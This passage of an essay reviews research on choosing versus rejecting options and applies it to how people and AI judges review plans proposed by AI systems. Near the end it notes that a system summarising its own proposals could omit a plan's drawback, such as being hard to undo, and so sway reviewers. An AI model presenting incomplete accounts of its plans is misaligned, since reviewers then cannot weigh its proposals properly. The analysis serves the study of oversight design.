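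Careless rejection could explain this, because people would sometimes keep the worse product, which is then more likely to lose to a new one. The second experiment allows a better check. Each of 52 students saw four products per category, choosing from one pair and rejecting from the other. Before each pair, the word for the task appeared in green or red. When the students later picked between the product they had chosen and the one they had kept by rejecting the other, they picked the chosen one 55% of the time.

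If the products' rankings are random and 15% of rejections are mistakes, the expected figure is exactly 55%. But the same mistakes would leave some good products among the rejected ones, so the rejected products should beat those that students had passed over when choosing, again 55% of the time. They won only 48% of the time, about six standard errors lower. This calculation isn't in the paper, and students might come to like a product less after rejecting it, which would hide some mistakes. Still, noise alone can't explain both figures. Students saw a clear reminder before every pair, so they may have made few mistakes.

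### Thinking harder and answering less reliably

Rejecters seem to take longer to decide. In Laran and Wilcox's first experiment they averaged 18.2 seconds, compared with 14.7 for choosers, and Chen's online participants showed a similar gap. But a rejecter may first work out which option she prefers and then name the other, and this extra step would take time and add a chance of error. She can therefore be slower and less accurate without having thought any more about the holidays or apartments.

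Some of the apparent noise may also come from people changing their minds. Suppose 70% of people initially lean towards an option, and careful thought then changes the minds of a quarter of them and a quarter of those who lean the other way. The share who keep the option falls to 60%, exactly as it would if a quarter of rejecters misread the question. The percentages in the 2021 replication are therefore not enough to distinguish people who reconsidered from people who misread.

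In the practice question, some of the people Chen asked to reject an option gave up a sure gain for a sure loss. Careful thought can't justify that, so at least those people were confused. The confusion may come mainly at the start, with careful thought following once people are used to the task. That would explain why Chen found large errors online and almost none among students whom she reminded of the task.

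A third way to reconcile the findings is to consider whether the task suits the options. Rejecting one of two good options is unnatural, which may make people slower and more prone to mistakes. Rejecting one of two bad options should be quicker and more reliable. On this view, the findings disagree partly because researchers have usually compared choosing and rejecting using good options, then generalized the result to all rejecting.

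Some of these ideas have more independent support than others. Several independent groups have found that people look at the option they are about to name and that decisions feel easier when the task suits the options, though they used different materials and designs. Later work also supports the finding that people keep more extras when deleting than when adding. But no independent team seems to have published a direct replication of Sokolova and Krishna's experiments or Laran and Wilcox's, which provide most of the evidence that people think more carefully when rejecting.

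One experiment could separate the explanations. People would practice enough to remove confusion, then choose or reject from both good and bad pairs, and answer the same problems again a few days later. In some pairs, one option would be better in every respect. If rejecters think harder, they should seldom give up the clearly better option, and their answers should be at least as stable as the choosers'. If they are only confused, they should do worse on both measures with good and bad pairs alike. If the match between the task and the options matters most, rejecters should do worse with the good pairs and better with the bad ones.

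## What happens when there are more than two options?

With more than two options, rejecting is the same task as choosing one only if the person rejects all but one. This takes more steps, since someone with six plans has to reject five of them instead of naming one. Suppose someone strikes out the plans one at a time, with a 5% chance at each step of striking out their favourite by mistake. The favourite then survives 90% of the time on a list of three, 77% on a list of six and 63% on a list of ten. If people worked this way, the difference between choosing and rejecting would grow with the length of the list.

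### Three lotteries and six lotteries

Shafir gave 139 people the three-lottery problem, in which rejecters had to give up two lotteries. If people chose and rejected consistently, the percentage choosing a lottery and the percentage rejecting it would still add up to 100, because everyone who doesn't keep a lottery has rejected it. For the enriched lottery, the total was 117, roughly two standard errors above 100.

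Two of the three lotteries offered the same $50 prize, one with a 50% chance of winning and the other with a 60% chance. Nobody has a reason to prefer the lower chance, so anyone who ended up with it probably made a careless mistake. In the 2021 repeat, at least 17% of rejecters did, on the corrected count. That is close to the 16% expected if 48% of them guessed, the rate that fitted the two-option problems.

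Shafir then increased the number of lotteries to six and used four groups. One group chose a single lottery, one rejected a single lottery, one chose five and one rejected five. He compared the groups' rankings of the lotteries with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups put the lotteries in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Groups compared | Wording | Lotteries each person keeps | Rank correlation |
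|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one, reject five | Opposite | One in both groups | 1.0 |
| Reject one, choose five | Opposite | Five in both groups | .89 |
| Choose one, choose five | Same | One in the first group, five in the second | .43 |

Groups whose tasks had the same logical result agreed, even though the wording was opposite. Groups that shared only the word "choose" agreed much less. Shafir interprets this to mean that people turned the long task into the short one, so someone told to reject five looked for the one to keep, and someone told to choose five looked for the one to drop. Six lotteries can be ordered in 720 ways, so two unrelated orders would match exactly once in 720 times. A correlation of .43 or higher would occur by chance about one time in five.

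The low correlation could arise even if everyone was consistent, because a risky lottery can be the favourite of many people and the least favourite of many others. Such a lottery would be picked often when everyone keeps one and dropped often when everyone drops one. The perfect correlation doesn't rule out noisy rejection, because it compares only the order of the lotteries. If some of the people rejecting five had guessed, the share keeping each lottery would move towards one sixth, but the order would stay the same.

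Shafir's results with six lotteries suggest that a reviewer told to strike out all but one plan on a long list will mostly do what she would have done if told to pick one. She finds the plan she wants and crosses out the others, so she makes one decision instead of nine, and the errors don't accumulate as they did in the calculation above. The wording would then matter most on short lists, where rejecting is manageable as a task in its own right. But each of Shafir's lotteries took about a line to describe, and people could take in all six at once. Someone reading ten long proposals may strike out the poor ones as she reaches them, before she has a favourite, and she would then be rejecting options rather than choosing one.

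A reviewer told to veto just one plan from the list looks for the worst one, so her answer gives little information about which of the others should be chosen.

### Longer shortlists from striking out

People with many options often start by making a shortlist with no fixed length. The shortlist is fairly reliably longer when they reject unsuitable options than when they choose suitable ones.

In *Decision bias and personnel selection strategies*, Huber, Neale and Northcraft (1987) found that participants sent more job applicants to interview when they had to say whom to reject than when they had to say whom to accept. As their title indicates, they treated the gap as a bias in the decision maker. Shafir pointed instead to what the participants were reading. Applicants list their strengths on a résumé and leave out their weaknesses, so someone looking for reasons to reject finds few and leaves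 most people in. If he is right, adding a few honest weaknesses to every application should lead rejecters to send fewer applicants to interview, and perhaps reverse the gap.

Résumés alone can't explain the gap, because it also appears with questions that have a correct answer. In *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment*, Yaniv and Schul (1997) gave people questions with several possible answers and had them either include the likely ones or eliminate the least likely. The people who eliminated answers kept significantly more of them, and the correct one was more often among those they kept.

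To explain this, Yaniv and Schul suggest that people use two cut-offs. Suppose a student rates ten careers from 1 to 10, giving each a different rating. When she includes careers, she wants a good reason to add each one, so she picks those rated 7 or higher and ends up with four. When she eliminates careers, she wants a good reason to remove each one, so she strikes out those rated 4 or lower and ends up with six. The careers rated 5 and 6 are only on the second list. With a single cut-off, both methods would produce the same list.

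In *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000), Yaniv and Schul tested this with realistic career decisions, using options whose strength they had measured beforehand. People again ended up with longer lists when they eliminated options than when they included them. The procedure made the most difference to whether middling careers were on the final list, as the two cut-offs imply. Yaniv and Schul attribute the cut-offs to the starting point. Every option is initially outside the list when people include and on it when they eliminate, and people need a reason to move one. The starting point mattered in the same way for the optional extras in the product studies by Park and colleagues.

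The two cut-offs also affect the combined share. When the number of options to keep is fixed, a low combined share for one option means a high one for another, but this doesn't hold when the shortlist can be any length. In this student's case, the careers rated 5 and 6 have a combined share of 0 because she neither picks them nor strikes them out.

A middling option therefore behaves much like Shafir's plain option. But the accounts make different predictions about an enriched option whose advantages and drawbacks roughly cancel out. If only overall strength matters, the option is middling, so eliminators should keep it on their shortlist and includers should leave it off theirs. Compatibility predicts the reverse, because includers should add it for its advantages and eliminators should remove it for its drawbacks. A shortlist experiment with a few such options would be a good test that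 doesn't depend on pairs of parents.

*Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (Yaniv, Schul and colleagues, 2002) reports a study of the 1999 Israeli parliamentary election, in which many parties competed. Some respondents predicted which parties would win seats, and others predicted which would not. Respondents who ruled parties out were left with more possible winners than those who picked winners directly. The gap was larger for parties with middling chances than for clear winners or losers, and larger among people who knew less about politics. Less informed respondents are unsure about more parties, so more parties fall between their cut-off for picking a party and their cut-off for ruling one out. Yaniv and colleagues connect this with a puzzle in opinion polling, in which people are more willing to say that the law should not allow something than that it should forbid it.

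### Whether the best option survives

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer by chance alone. If a question has four possible answers, a person who keeps two at random keeps the right one 50% of the time, and a person who keeps three keeps it 75% of the time. So the greater accuracy that Yaniv and Schul found among eliminators, who kept longer lists, needn't mean that eliminating improves judgment.

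In all three experiments in *Selection of strategies for narrowing choice options* (Heller, Levin and Goransson, 2002), eliminating options led to longer lists than including them. Once the analysis accounted for the number of options kept, the quality of people's decisions didn't depend on the method they used. A person who includes options but aims for a slightly longer list should therefore do as well as one who eliminates.

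In *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making*, Levin, Jasper and Forbes (1998) asked people to narrow 24 cars to one in three stages, and in a second experiment to do the same with 32 graduate schools. At each stage, some people recorded the options they would include and others the options they would exclude. Those who excluded had significantly more options left after the first and second stages, whether or not the descriptions had missing information. Levin and colleagues conclude that people keep options they are unsure about when excluding and drop them when including. The final choices, however, did not differ systematically between the groups.

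This agrees with Shafir's result for six lotteries, since a person who must end with one option may well be looking for that option by the last stage, whatever the instructions. It also suggests that most of the extra options excluders kept were not serious contenders. But this is not a strong test, because a moderate shift toward one option is hard to detect when final choices can be spread over 24 cars or 32 schools. And if the enriched and plain cars were about equally appealing, there would be no reason to expect the totals to shift in one direction.

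The size of the effect on length varies. In *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice*, Jasper and Ansted (2008) had 76 students imagine running a hospital's organ allocation team and narrow down 16 patients. The students chose whether to include or exclude. Excluders kept an average of 8.40 patients and includers 8.15. Jasper and Ansted report this difference as significant (p = .03), but it is only a quarter of a patient, and the precision of their other comparisons implies a standard error of about half a patient. Their test may have detected something other than this difference, because it treated political views as a continuous score. Among the students they classed as liberals, excluders kept about one and a half patients more than includers. Among conservatives told that organs were plentiful, excluders kept about two fewer. Because the students chose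 their own method, its effect is also mixed with differences between people who prefer one method or the other.

The number of organs had a much larger effect. Students told there were probably 14 to 16 organs kept 10.35 patients on average, while those told there were probably 3 to 5 kept 6.49. So an organiser can affect the length of a shortlist more by saying how many places there are than by changing "include" to "exclude".

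When people are free to either include or exclude options, they don't always prefer the same method. Jasper and Ansted describe a 2001 study by Levin and others in which 81% of people deciding whom to hire wanted to include, while 61% of those deciding whom to fire wanted to exclude. For stocks, most people preferred to include, whether they were adding to a portfolio (70%) or removing from one (74%). Heller and colleagues found that about 70% of people chose to exclude when a question had a single correct answer, as students often do in multiple-choice exams, and that people were more likely to exclude when they found the question harder.

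The shortlist studies also complicate the claim that rejecters think harder. In *Information processing at successive stages of decision making*, Levin, Huneke and Jasper found that includers cut their lists further. Participants who enjoyed thinking searched in greater depth and breadth and tended to make better selections, especially when including. According to Jasper and Ansted, the same study found that including takes more effort than excluding, but Sokolova and Krishna's experiments suggest the opposite. The results may differ partly because one serious flaw is enough to exclude an option from a long list, whereas including it means checking that it has no such flaw and has some real merit.

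### Picking the worst as picking the best in reverse

Market researchers and health economists often ask people to name both the best and the worst item in a set, since two answers are more informative than one. To combine the answers, they need a theory of how the two are related. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, worked out the mathematics for a family of such theories. In a common version, each option *x* has a value *v*(*x*), and the probability that a person names it as the best is

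P(*x* is best) = e^*v*(*x*) / (sum of e^*v* over all the options)

The probability that she names it as the worst comes from the same formula with the signs reversed, so that −*v* replaces *v* throughout. Picking the worst is then the same act as picking the best, applied to a scale turned upside down. For plans A, B and C with values of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these percentages:

| | Named best | Named worst | Left after striking out the worst twice |
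|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 9% | 70% |
| B | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| C | 9% | 67% | 5% |

The last column comes from applying the formula twice. For example, A survives if the person strikes out C (67%) and then prefers A to B (73%), or strikes out B (24%) and then prefers A to C (88%), which comes to 70%. So even under this theory, picking one plan and striking out two give slightly different results. Here the extra step helps the favourite, because someone who strikes out the weakest plan first is unlikely to eliminate the best one. Extra steps only did harm in the earlier calculation because it used a constant 5% risk of a mistake, whereas the formula makes mistakes rare when the options are far apart.

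With two options, the formula makes the probability of naming A as the best equal to the probability of naming B as the worst. The shares of people choosing A and rejecting A therefore always add up to 100%, so the formula can't produce Shafir's custody result.

The evidence on whether real answers follow the rule is mixed. Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable*, asked some people for the best option in a set, some for the worst and some for both. One experiment tested judgments of area and another tested consumer preferences. They concluded that the two kinds of answer are interchangeable. A companion paper by the same team, *Integrating Cognitive Process and Descriptive Models of Attitudes and Preferences*, extended a model of simple decisions to choices of the best and worst among more complex options. The model had already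 explained both people's answers and their response times in simple decisions.

The area experiment is a weak test of compatibility, however. The largest rectangle has no drawbacks to weigh against its size, so the question cannot shift weight between the two. Consumer products do have advantages and drawbacks, but unless some are enriched and others plain, a shift in weights would affect them all about equally and be easy to miss.

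*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* (2014) reaches the opposite conclusion, that best and worst answers come from different processes. People asked for both seem to decide in two steps, and they are more likely to choose the worst option first. The coefficients, which measure how strongly an option's features influence the answer, were larger for the second decision than for the first, and larger for worst choices than for best ones.

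In this kind of model, larger coefficients mean that answers depend more on the options and less on chance. People were therefore *more* consistent when asked for the worst, whereas they should have been less consistent if rejecting is noisier than choosing. Naming the worst of several products is often easy, though, because one of them has an obvious fault, while the best two or three may be close. Someone rejecting one of two good holidays has no obvious fault to go by. The noise in Chen's experiments and the 2021 replication may therefore be specific to pairs of options, and striking the first few plans off a long list may not be as error-prone.

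### A different winner from striking out plans one at a time

A reviewer with a consistent ranking of the plans ends up with the same winner whether she chooses one or strikes out the others, since the last plan left is her top-ranked one. The winner can change if her weights depend on the task. Suppose she has four plans and, as in the compatibility formula, counts drawbacks at half weight when choosing and double weight when striking out.

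| Plan | Advantages | Drawbacks | Score when choosing | Score when striking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −6 | 7 | −2 |
| B | +7 | −3 | 5.5 | 1 |
| C | +4 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| D | +5 | −4 | 3 | −3 |

If she picks one plan, she picks A. If she instead strikes out the lowest-scoring plan each time, she removes D, then A, then B, leaving C, which ranked only third when she was choosing.

The result also depends on when she switches from rejecting to choosing, and Shafir's six lotteries suggest that people make this switch without being told to. If she strikes out D and then chooses from the remaining three, A wins. If she strikes out D and A and then chooses between the last two, B wins. Three reviewers with identical opinions could therefore end up with three different plans. The weights in this example are more extreme than the experiments can establish. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2,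 she would still pick A if she only chose, but B would be left if she only rejected. The plan most at risk is always the contender with the largest drawbacks, because she can strike it out before she asks which plan she wants.

With several reviewers, the winner can change even if every one of them is consistent. Suppose 100 people have ranked three plans as follows:

| Reviewers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
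|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If each reviewer votes for one plan, A wins with 40 votes, against 35 for C and 25 for B. If each reviewer votes to strike out one plan, A gets 60 votes and is eliminated. In the second round, the 65 reviewers who prefer B to C strike out C, so B wins despite having the fewest first choices. A is an extreme case of a divisive plan, since it is the favourite of the largest group and the last choice of the majority. The result changes because the organiser counts votes between the rounds. If each reviewer privately struck out two plans and the organiser then counted the plans left, A would win again with 40.

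## Does "approve one" or "veto the rest" change which AI plan wins?

Some AI systems write a plan and wait for a decision before carrying it out. Eric Drexler's *The open agency model* proposes a general design built around this step. It divides the work among separate systems, whereas much writing on AI safety imagines a single agent that makes its own plans and acts on them. Someone gives a goal to several generative models, which return a variety of plans. Independent systems compare and criticise the plans and help select one. Other systems then carry it out in small steps, while monitoring systems check the results and prompt revisions.

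Drexler divides the work into roles and allows that a large, capable model could fill any of them, so the reviewer who makes the final decision may be a person or a model. His everyday example is travel planning, where a system proposes alternatives, advises on them and makes the reservations. The traveller in Shafir's holiday problem could be using such a system.

Most plans in an open agency are never carried out. Drexler writes about both selecting and discarding plans, and if procedure invariance held, it wouldn't matter which one the reviewer did. In an approve-one review, the reviewer names the plan to carry out, while in a veto-the-rest review, she strikes out plans until one is left. Shafir's results suggest that the two reviews could produce different winners, but his participants were deciding about things like holidays, lotteries and parents, so applying the results to plans from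 AI systems is an extrapolation.

One reader of *The open agency model* objected that selecting among plans adds little. A reviewer who picked one of four billion proposals would convey only 32 bits of information about what she wants, while each proposal might run to thousands of bytes. The reader would rather have her compare two proposals, give feedback and repeat. By this measure, approving one of four plans conveys two bits, while striking out the other three in order, worst first, conveys about 4.6 bits because it gives her whole ranking. But this measure covers only how much the systems learn about her wishes, and a two-bit answer can still determine whether a company overwrites its customer records.

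### Vetoing the rest and stopping a plan that would otherwise run

"Veto" can also mean that the system announces the plan it recommends and carries it out unless someone objects. This changes the default, which is what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer does | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one | Names the plan to carry out | Nothing runs |
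| Veto the rest | Strikes out plans until one is left | Nothing runs |
| Goes ahead unless vetoed | Stops the recommended plan if she objects | The recommended plan runs |

Suppose a system recommends 100 plans, one after another, and the reviewer is too busy to look at 20 of them. She would stop 10 of the 80 she does look at, however the question is worded. If each plan needs her approval, 70 run. If each plan goes ahead unless she vetoes it, 90 run, because the 20 she didn't look at also go ahead.

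A default can matter even when the reviewer looks at every plan. In the shortlist experiments, middling options tended to stay where they started. If reviewers treat plans the same way, a middling plan will wait if it needs approval but run if it goes ahead unless vetoed.

A company that replaces "approve a plan" with "object within an hour or we proceed" changes both the wording of the request and what happens when nobody responds. If more risky plans run afterwards, the company can't tell how much of the increase comes from each change.

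A veto-the-rest review can accidentally let a plan run by default. If a reviewer strikes out two of four plans and is then called away, the system has to wait for her or pick one of the remaining two. If it picks the one it ranks higher, that plan runs because nobody vetoed it. An unfinished approve-one review doesn't raise this problem, because the reviewer hasn't named any plan yet.

### People checking an agent's plan

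Reviewers often see only one plan, and rejecting it doesn't settle what happens instead, so approving and rejecting are no longer two ways of making the same choice. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this kind of review in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card debt or booking a flight. An assistant running on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. In one group, 121 participants could edit the plans, while the other 127 could not. About half of each group also oversaw the execution. For each step, they saw the action the assistant proposed and could click "Proceed", send feedback or specify a different action.

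Approving took one click on a button, whereas objecting meant writing a message or filling in a form. Even so, participants specified an action themselves 445 times.

Three of the six plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers counted trust as calibrated when people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the tasks with correct plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the others. The scores differed this much because people trusted most plans, whether or not they were correct. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, the average rate of trust was about 87% for both kinds.

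Some of that trust was reasonable. When nobody intervened, the flawed plan for repaying the credit card worked 78% of the time, and the flawed plan for booking a television repair worked 44%. The correct plan for a trip to Japan worked only 6% of the time, because the assistant tended to select the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. But the currency plan never worked without editing, because it put two transactions into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Between 80% and 89% of people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

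Editing raised the currency plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but it lowered the correct plans' averages from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

These results limit what a change of wording can do, because compatibility gives a drawback more weight only if the reviewer has noticed it. A veto question would help with a plan like the currency one only if it made people look harder for faults. It might, since the rejecters in Chen's laboratory study mentioned more drawbacks than the choosers did, though the two groups made about the same decisions. He and colleagues gave everyone one plan per task and didn't vary the question, so their experiment can't show whether people would have caught more flaws if asked which plan to stop.

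### Models asked to choose, reject and eliminate

If a model does the reviewing, researchers can ask it to approve one option or veto the rest as often as they like. Most such tests use exam questions with a right answer, so they can show whether models make more mistakes when rejecting, as noisy rejection implies, but not whether models give drawbacks more weight. That would require options that mix strong advantages with strong drawbacks, which wrong exam answers don't.

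In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) ran the experiment closest to Shafir's two-option design. They cut multiple-choice questions down to one right and one wrong answer, then asked models to pick the right answer in one condition and the wrong answer in the other. They tested GPT-3.5 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon on 500 questions from each of four sets. Every model was less accurate when it had to pick the wrong answer.

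The smaller models often scored below 50% on that task. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models must have answered backwards, naming the right answer when the question asked for the wrong one. Some of Chen's participants made the same mistake on her practice question. The larger models lost less accuracy, which suggested that better models might lose none.

The researchers also measured how often a model's answers to the choosing and rejecting questions agreed. When GPT-3.5 answered without writing out its reasoning, they agreed on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the set. When it answered the choosing question twice, its answers matched 97% or 98% of the time. Randomness therefore accounts for only 2 or 3 points of the disagreement, and the change of question accounts for the rest. The choosing and rejecting answers disagreed about 20% of the time on average, close to the 24%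 error rate that fits the 2021 human replication, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

When LLaMA-2 eliminated wrong answers one at a time from a full list, its accuracy fell with each elimination. People rejecting five of Shafir's six lotteries seem to have avoided this problem by looking for the one to keep. A model that follows the instruction literally risks rejecting the best plan with each veto.

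Newer models do much better. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, a model listed every option it thought was wrong. Its score on each question was the share of wrong options it eliminated, or zero if it eliminated the right one. These scores aren't directly comparable with ordinary accuracy, but GPT-5's 97.3% on a set of school science questions means it kept the right answer at least 97.3% of the time. When choosing, it picked the right answer on 98.0% of the same questions. On a harder set of college questions, the figures were 92.5% and 93.8%.

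The researchers found a different problem with the Llama models, which were reluctant to rule options out. Llama 3.1 70B picked the right answer on 88.5% of the school questions but scored only 14.2% when eliminating, where a model that rules out nothing scores zero. In a veto-the-rest review, a model like this might reject only one plan out of four and so not reach a decision. Elimination also changed the ranking of the 31 models on the school questions more than rephrasing the standard instruction did (agreement with the standard ranking was 0.80 versus 0.93). A team that picks its reviewer model by ordinary accuracy may therefore not get the best one for vetoing.

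The researchers also checked whether a model asked to eliminate answers would reject the one it picked when asked to choose. Within a family of models, the larger ones and those that reason before answering did this less often.

In these tests, the models could eliminate as many options as they wanted. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) comes closer to veto-the-rest. Researchers showed two small vision models pictures with four written options each and told them to reject three. On bird pictures with options of equal length, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 64.9% when choosing to 52.8% when rejecting, about what it would score if it guessed at random on 30% of the questions and chose as usual on the rest. InternVL 2.5-8B's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 56.8%.

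The researchers had hoped that rejecting would weaken the models' bias toward longer options. They conclude that it consistently lowered accuracy and strengthened the bias, but their figures are more mixed. Rejecting raised Qwen's accuracy from 26.6% to 31.4% when the correct description of the bird was shorter than the others. The gap between Qwen's accuracy on long and short correct answers shrank from about 67 points to 50, while InternVL's stayed at about 50.

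The same models were also poor at rejecting everything. When the researchers replaced the right answer with "none of the above", Qwen selected it for 3.2% of the bird questions and InternVL for 17.7%. Both did almost perfectly when the wrong answers came from unrelated subjects. A reviewer with this habit would approve a plan even if every plan was bad. A veto-the-rest review has the same flaw because it must leave one plan.

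One experiment instead supports rejecting. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, had models judge pairs of answers and changed a single instruction, asking for the worse answer instead of the better one. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer | Extra pairs correct, out of 350 |
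|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% | about 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% | 8 |

All three judges also improved with a second set of pairs and with a much shorter prompt, although GPT-4o's gain on the second set was under one point. Song and colleagues offer two explanations but don't claim to distinguish between them. It may be easier to find one clear error in a bad answer than to say why a good answer is better. Or models may lean towards approval, and asking for the worse answer may counteract this.

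The judges' instructions probably also helped them avoid answering backwards. A judge that thought answer A was worse still had to end with a label stating that B was better than A. By contrast, Balepur and colleagues wrote their examples so that the reasoning about a wrong answer didn't mention the right one. A veto review that makes the model state which plan remains might therefore be more accurate than one that collects only the vetoes. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly with plans.

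The explanation about clear errors suggests that vetoing might suit a model when one plan contains a definite mistake, such as two transactions in a step that allows one, because asking for the worse plan directs the model to that mistake. If both plans are sound and differ in how they trade cost against risk, there is no error to find. Song and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for creative writing or open-ended chat, where the worse answer is harder to identify.

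In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) found that models often contradict themselves when asked which of several candidate answers are correct and then which are incorrect. The model can name any number of answers, as in the shortlist experiments. It may leave an answer off both lists because it is unsure, much as the student neither picked nor struck out the middling careers, but putting an answer on both lists is harder to justify.

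### Separating the wording from chance

Models also answer differently when the wording changes but the question stays the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. One option received 4.3% of answers in the first version and 68.8% in the second. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found that models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when they read about losses than when they read about gains. The gap shrank in all six models when they could first read two cards of extra information, though the researchers caution that the prompt format also changed and that most of the cards counted against the risky option.

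Both experiments changed the description and kept the question the same, so they resemble Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem more than Shafir's custody problem. They still suggest that the text of a plan can affect a model reviewer's decision as much as the instruction does.

A model may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, point out that when a judge's verdict changes after a rewording, the cause may be the wording or the randomness between calls, and a few repeated calls are not enough to tell which. Suppose a model ends up with plan A 70% of the time under both instructions. If a tester asks it once to approve and once to veto, the two results will differ 42% of the time, even though the instruction has no effect. To detect an effect of the wording, the tester has to repeat each instruction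 many times and compare the percentages. Feng and colleagues measured more than a million judgments from six judges and report that correcting for this randomness changes some conclusions.

A model's answers can also vary too little. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) ran GPT-3.5 on experiments from Many Labs 2 and had to exclude some from the analysis because the model gave almost the same answer every time. If a model reviewer gives the same answer every time, a plan's combined share can only be 0, 100 or 200. Wording would have less effect on a group of human reviewers with different tastes, because only those close to undecided would switch. If one model reviewed the same kind of plan everywhere, every case would go the same way.

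### A bold migration against a routine one

Suppose a company has to move its customer records to a new database, and its AI system proposes two plans. The bold plan needs no downtime and saves a lot of money, but it is hard to undo. The routine plan needs a short planned outage and is easy to undo. The bold plan is the enriched option, and a reviewer might give it the same points as the sunny holiday spot and give the routine plan the same points as the average one. As before, drawbacks count at half weight when choosing and double weight when rejecting, to represent compatibility.

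| Plan | Advantages | Drawbacks | Score in an approve-one review | Score in a veto-the-rest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +8 | −6 | 5 | −4 |
| Routine | +3 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 |

She approves the bold plan in one review and rejects it in the other because she is nearly undecided. If the records were irreplaceable and she gave the bold plan −12 for being hard to undo, she would end up with the routine plan under either instruction.

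Under noisy rejection, the result depends on how many reviewers like the bold plan. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes when approving, but 24% of them veto the plan they meant to keep, the rate that fits the 2021 data.

| Reviewers who approve the bold plan | Reviewers left with the bold plan after a veto |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% |

The same plan wins the majority under both instructions, and only the margin changes. But the direction of that change matters to anyone who adopts vetoing because it sounds more careful. Compatibility implies that vetoing hurts the bold plan, while noisy rejection implies that it helps the bold plan whenever most reviewers prefer the routine one. In the last row of the table, a third more reviewers end up with the plan that is hard to undo when they veto.

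A smaller margin can also change the outcome when only a few people vote. Suppose a company asks nine reviewers chosen at random. If 70% of possible reviewers prefer the bold plan in an approve-one review, it wins about 90% of the time. If 60% prefer it in a veto-the-rest review, it wins about 73% of the time. The smaller margin could therefore change the winner for about one panel in six, even though it wouldn't change the winner among a thousand reviewers.

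Compatibility may also add the 11 to 18 percentage points of rejection estimated from Shafir and Cheek's updated custody problems. If 70% approve a bold plan, noise would lower its support to 60% and compatibility would lower it further, to between 42% and 49%, so the majority could switch. If only 30% approve, noise would raise support to 40% and compatibility would lower it to between 22% and 29%, so the instruction would make little difference to an unpopular plan. These figures are extrapolated from decisions about parents, and nobody has shown that the two effects add together in this way.

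### What a lone reviewer would notice

A person who reviews the two migration plans alone probably wouldn't notice if the instruction affected her choice, because she sees only one instruction and answers once. She could defend approving the bold plan by citing the saving and the lack of downtime, or defend rejecting it because it is hard to undo. These reasons are all true, but she couldn't tell from them that the other instruction might have led her to the other plan.

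She may find vetoing more awkward and feel less sure of her answer, but the experiments by Perfecto and colleagues suggest she can't judge from this feeling whether she picked the better plan. Asking herself the other question afterwards might not help much either, because she would remember her first answer.

A company would need many records to detect the effect. Suppose vetoing lowers support for bold plans from 70% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need about 350 reviews with each instruction, which would take nearly three years at five comparable reviews a week. If the gap were 28 points, as in the first of the updated custody problems, about 45 reviews with each instruction would be enough.

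### Who writes the list of pros and cons

Reviewers usually decide from a summary, so whoever writes it determines how enriched each plan looks. No experiment described here tested this with plans from AI systems; it is an inference from the compatibility formula and from how people and models respond to incomplete or one-sided descriptions, such as résumés that leave out weaknesses.

The migration plans show how much the list can matter. One plan is harder to undo than the other, and a writer can list this single difference as a drawback of that plan or an advantage of the other. The table uses the same weights as before.

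| How the list treats undoing | Bold plan | Routine plan | Approve-one winner | Veto-the-rest winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly as a drawback of the bold plan | +8, −6 | +3, −1 | Bold (5 to 2.5) | Routine (1 to −4) |
| Only as an advantage of the routine plan | +8, 0 | +9, −1 | Routine (8.5 to 8) | Bold (8 to 7) |
| The bold plan's drawback is missing | +8, 0 | +3, −1 | Bold (8 to 2.5) | Bold (8 to 1) |

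In the first two rows, the plans are equally good if advantages and drawbacks have equal weight. The writer has only moved six points from one plan's drawbacks to the other plan's advantages, but this makes the routine plan the enriched one. Compatibility now predicts that the routine plan wins when the reviewer approves and loses when she vetoes. An organiser who knew only that vetoing counts against enriched plans would have to see the list to know which migration vetoing would favour.

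In the last row, the list omits that the bold plan is hard to undo, and the bold plan wins under both instructions. A system that writes up its own proposals could produce such a list without intending to mislead, just by describing what the plan achieves. Drexler's design partly guards against this by having independent critics examine the plans, but the protection depends on whether their objections reach the reviewer in a form she reads.

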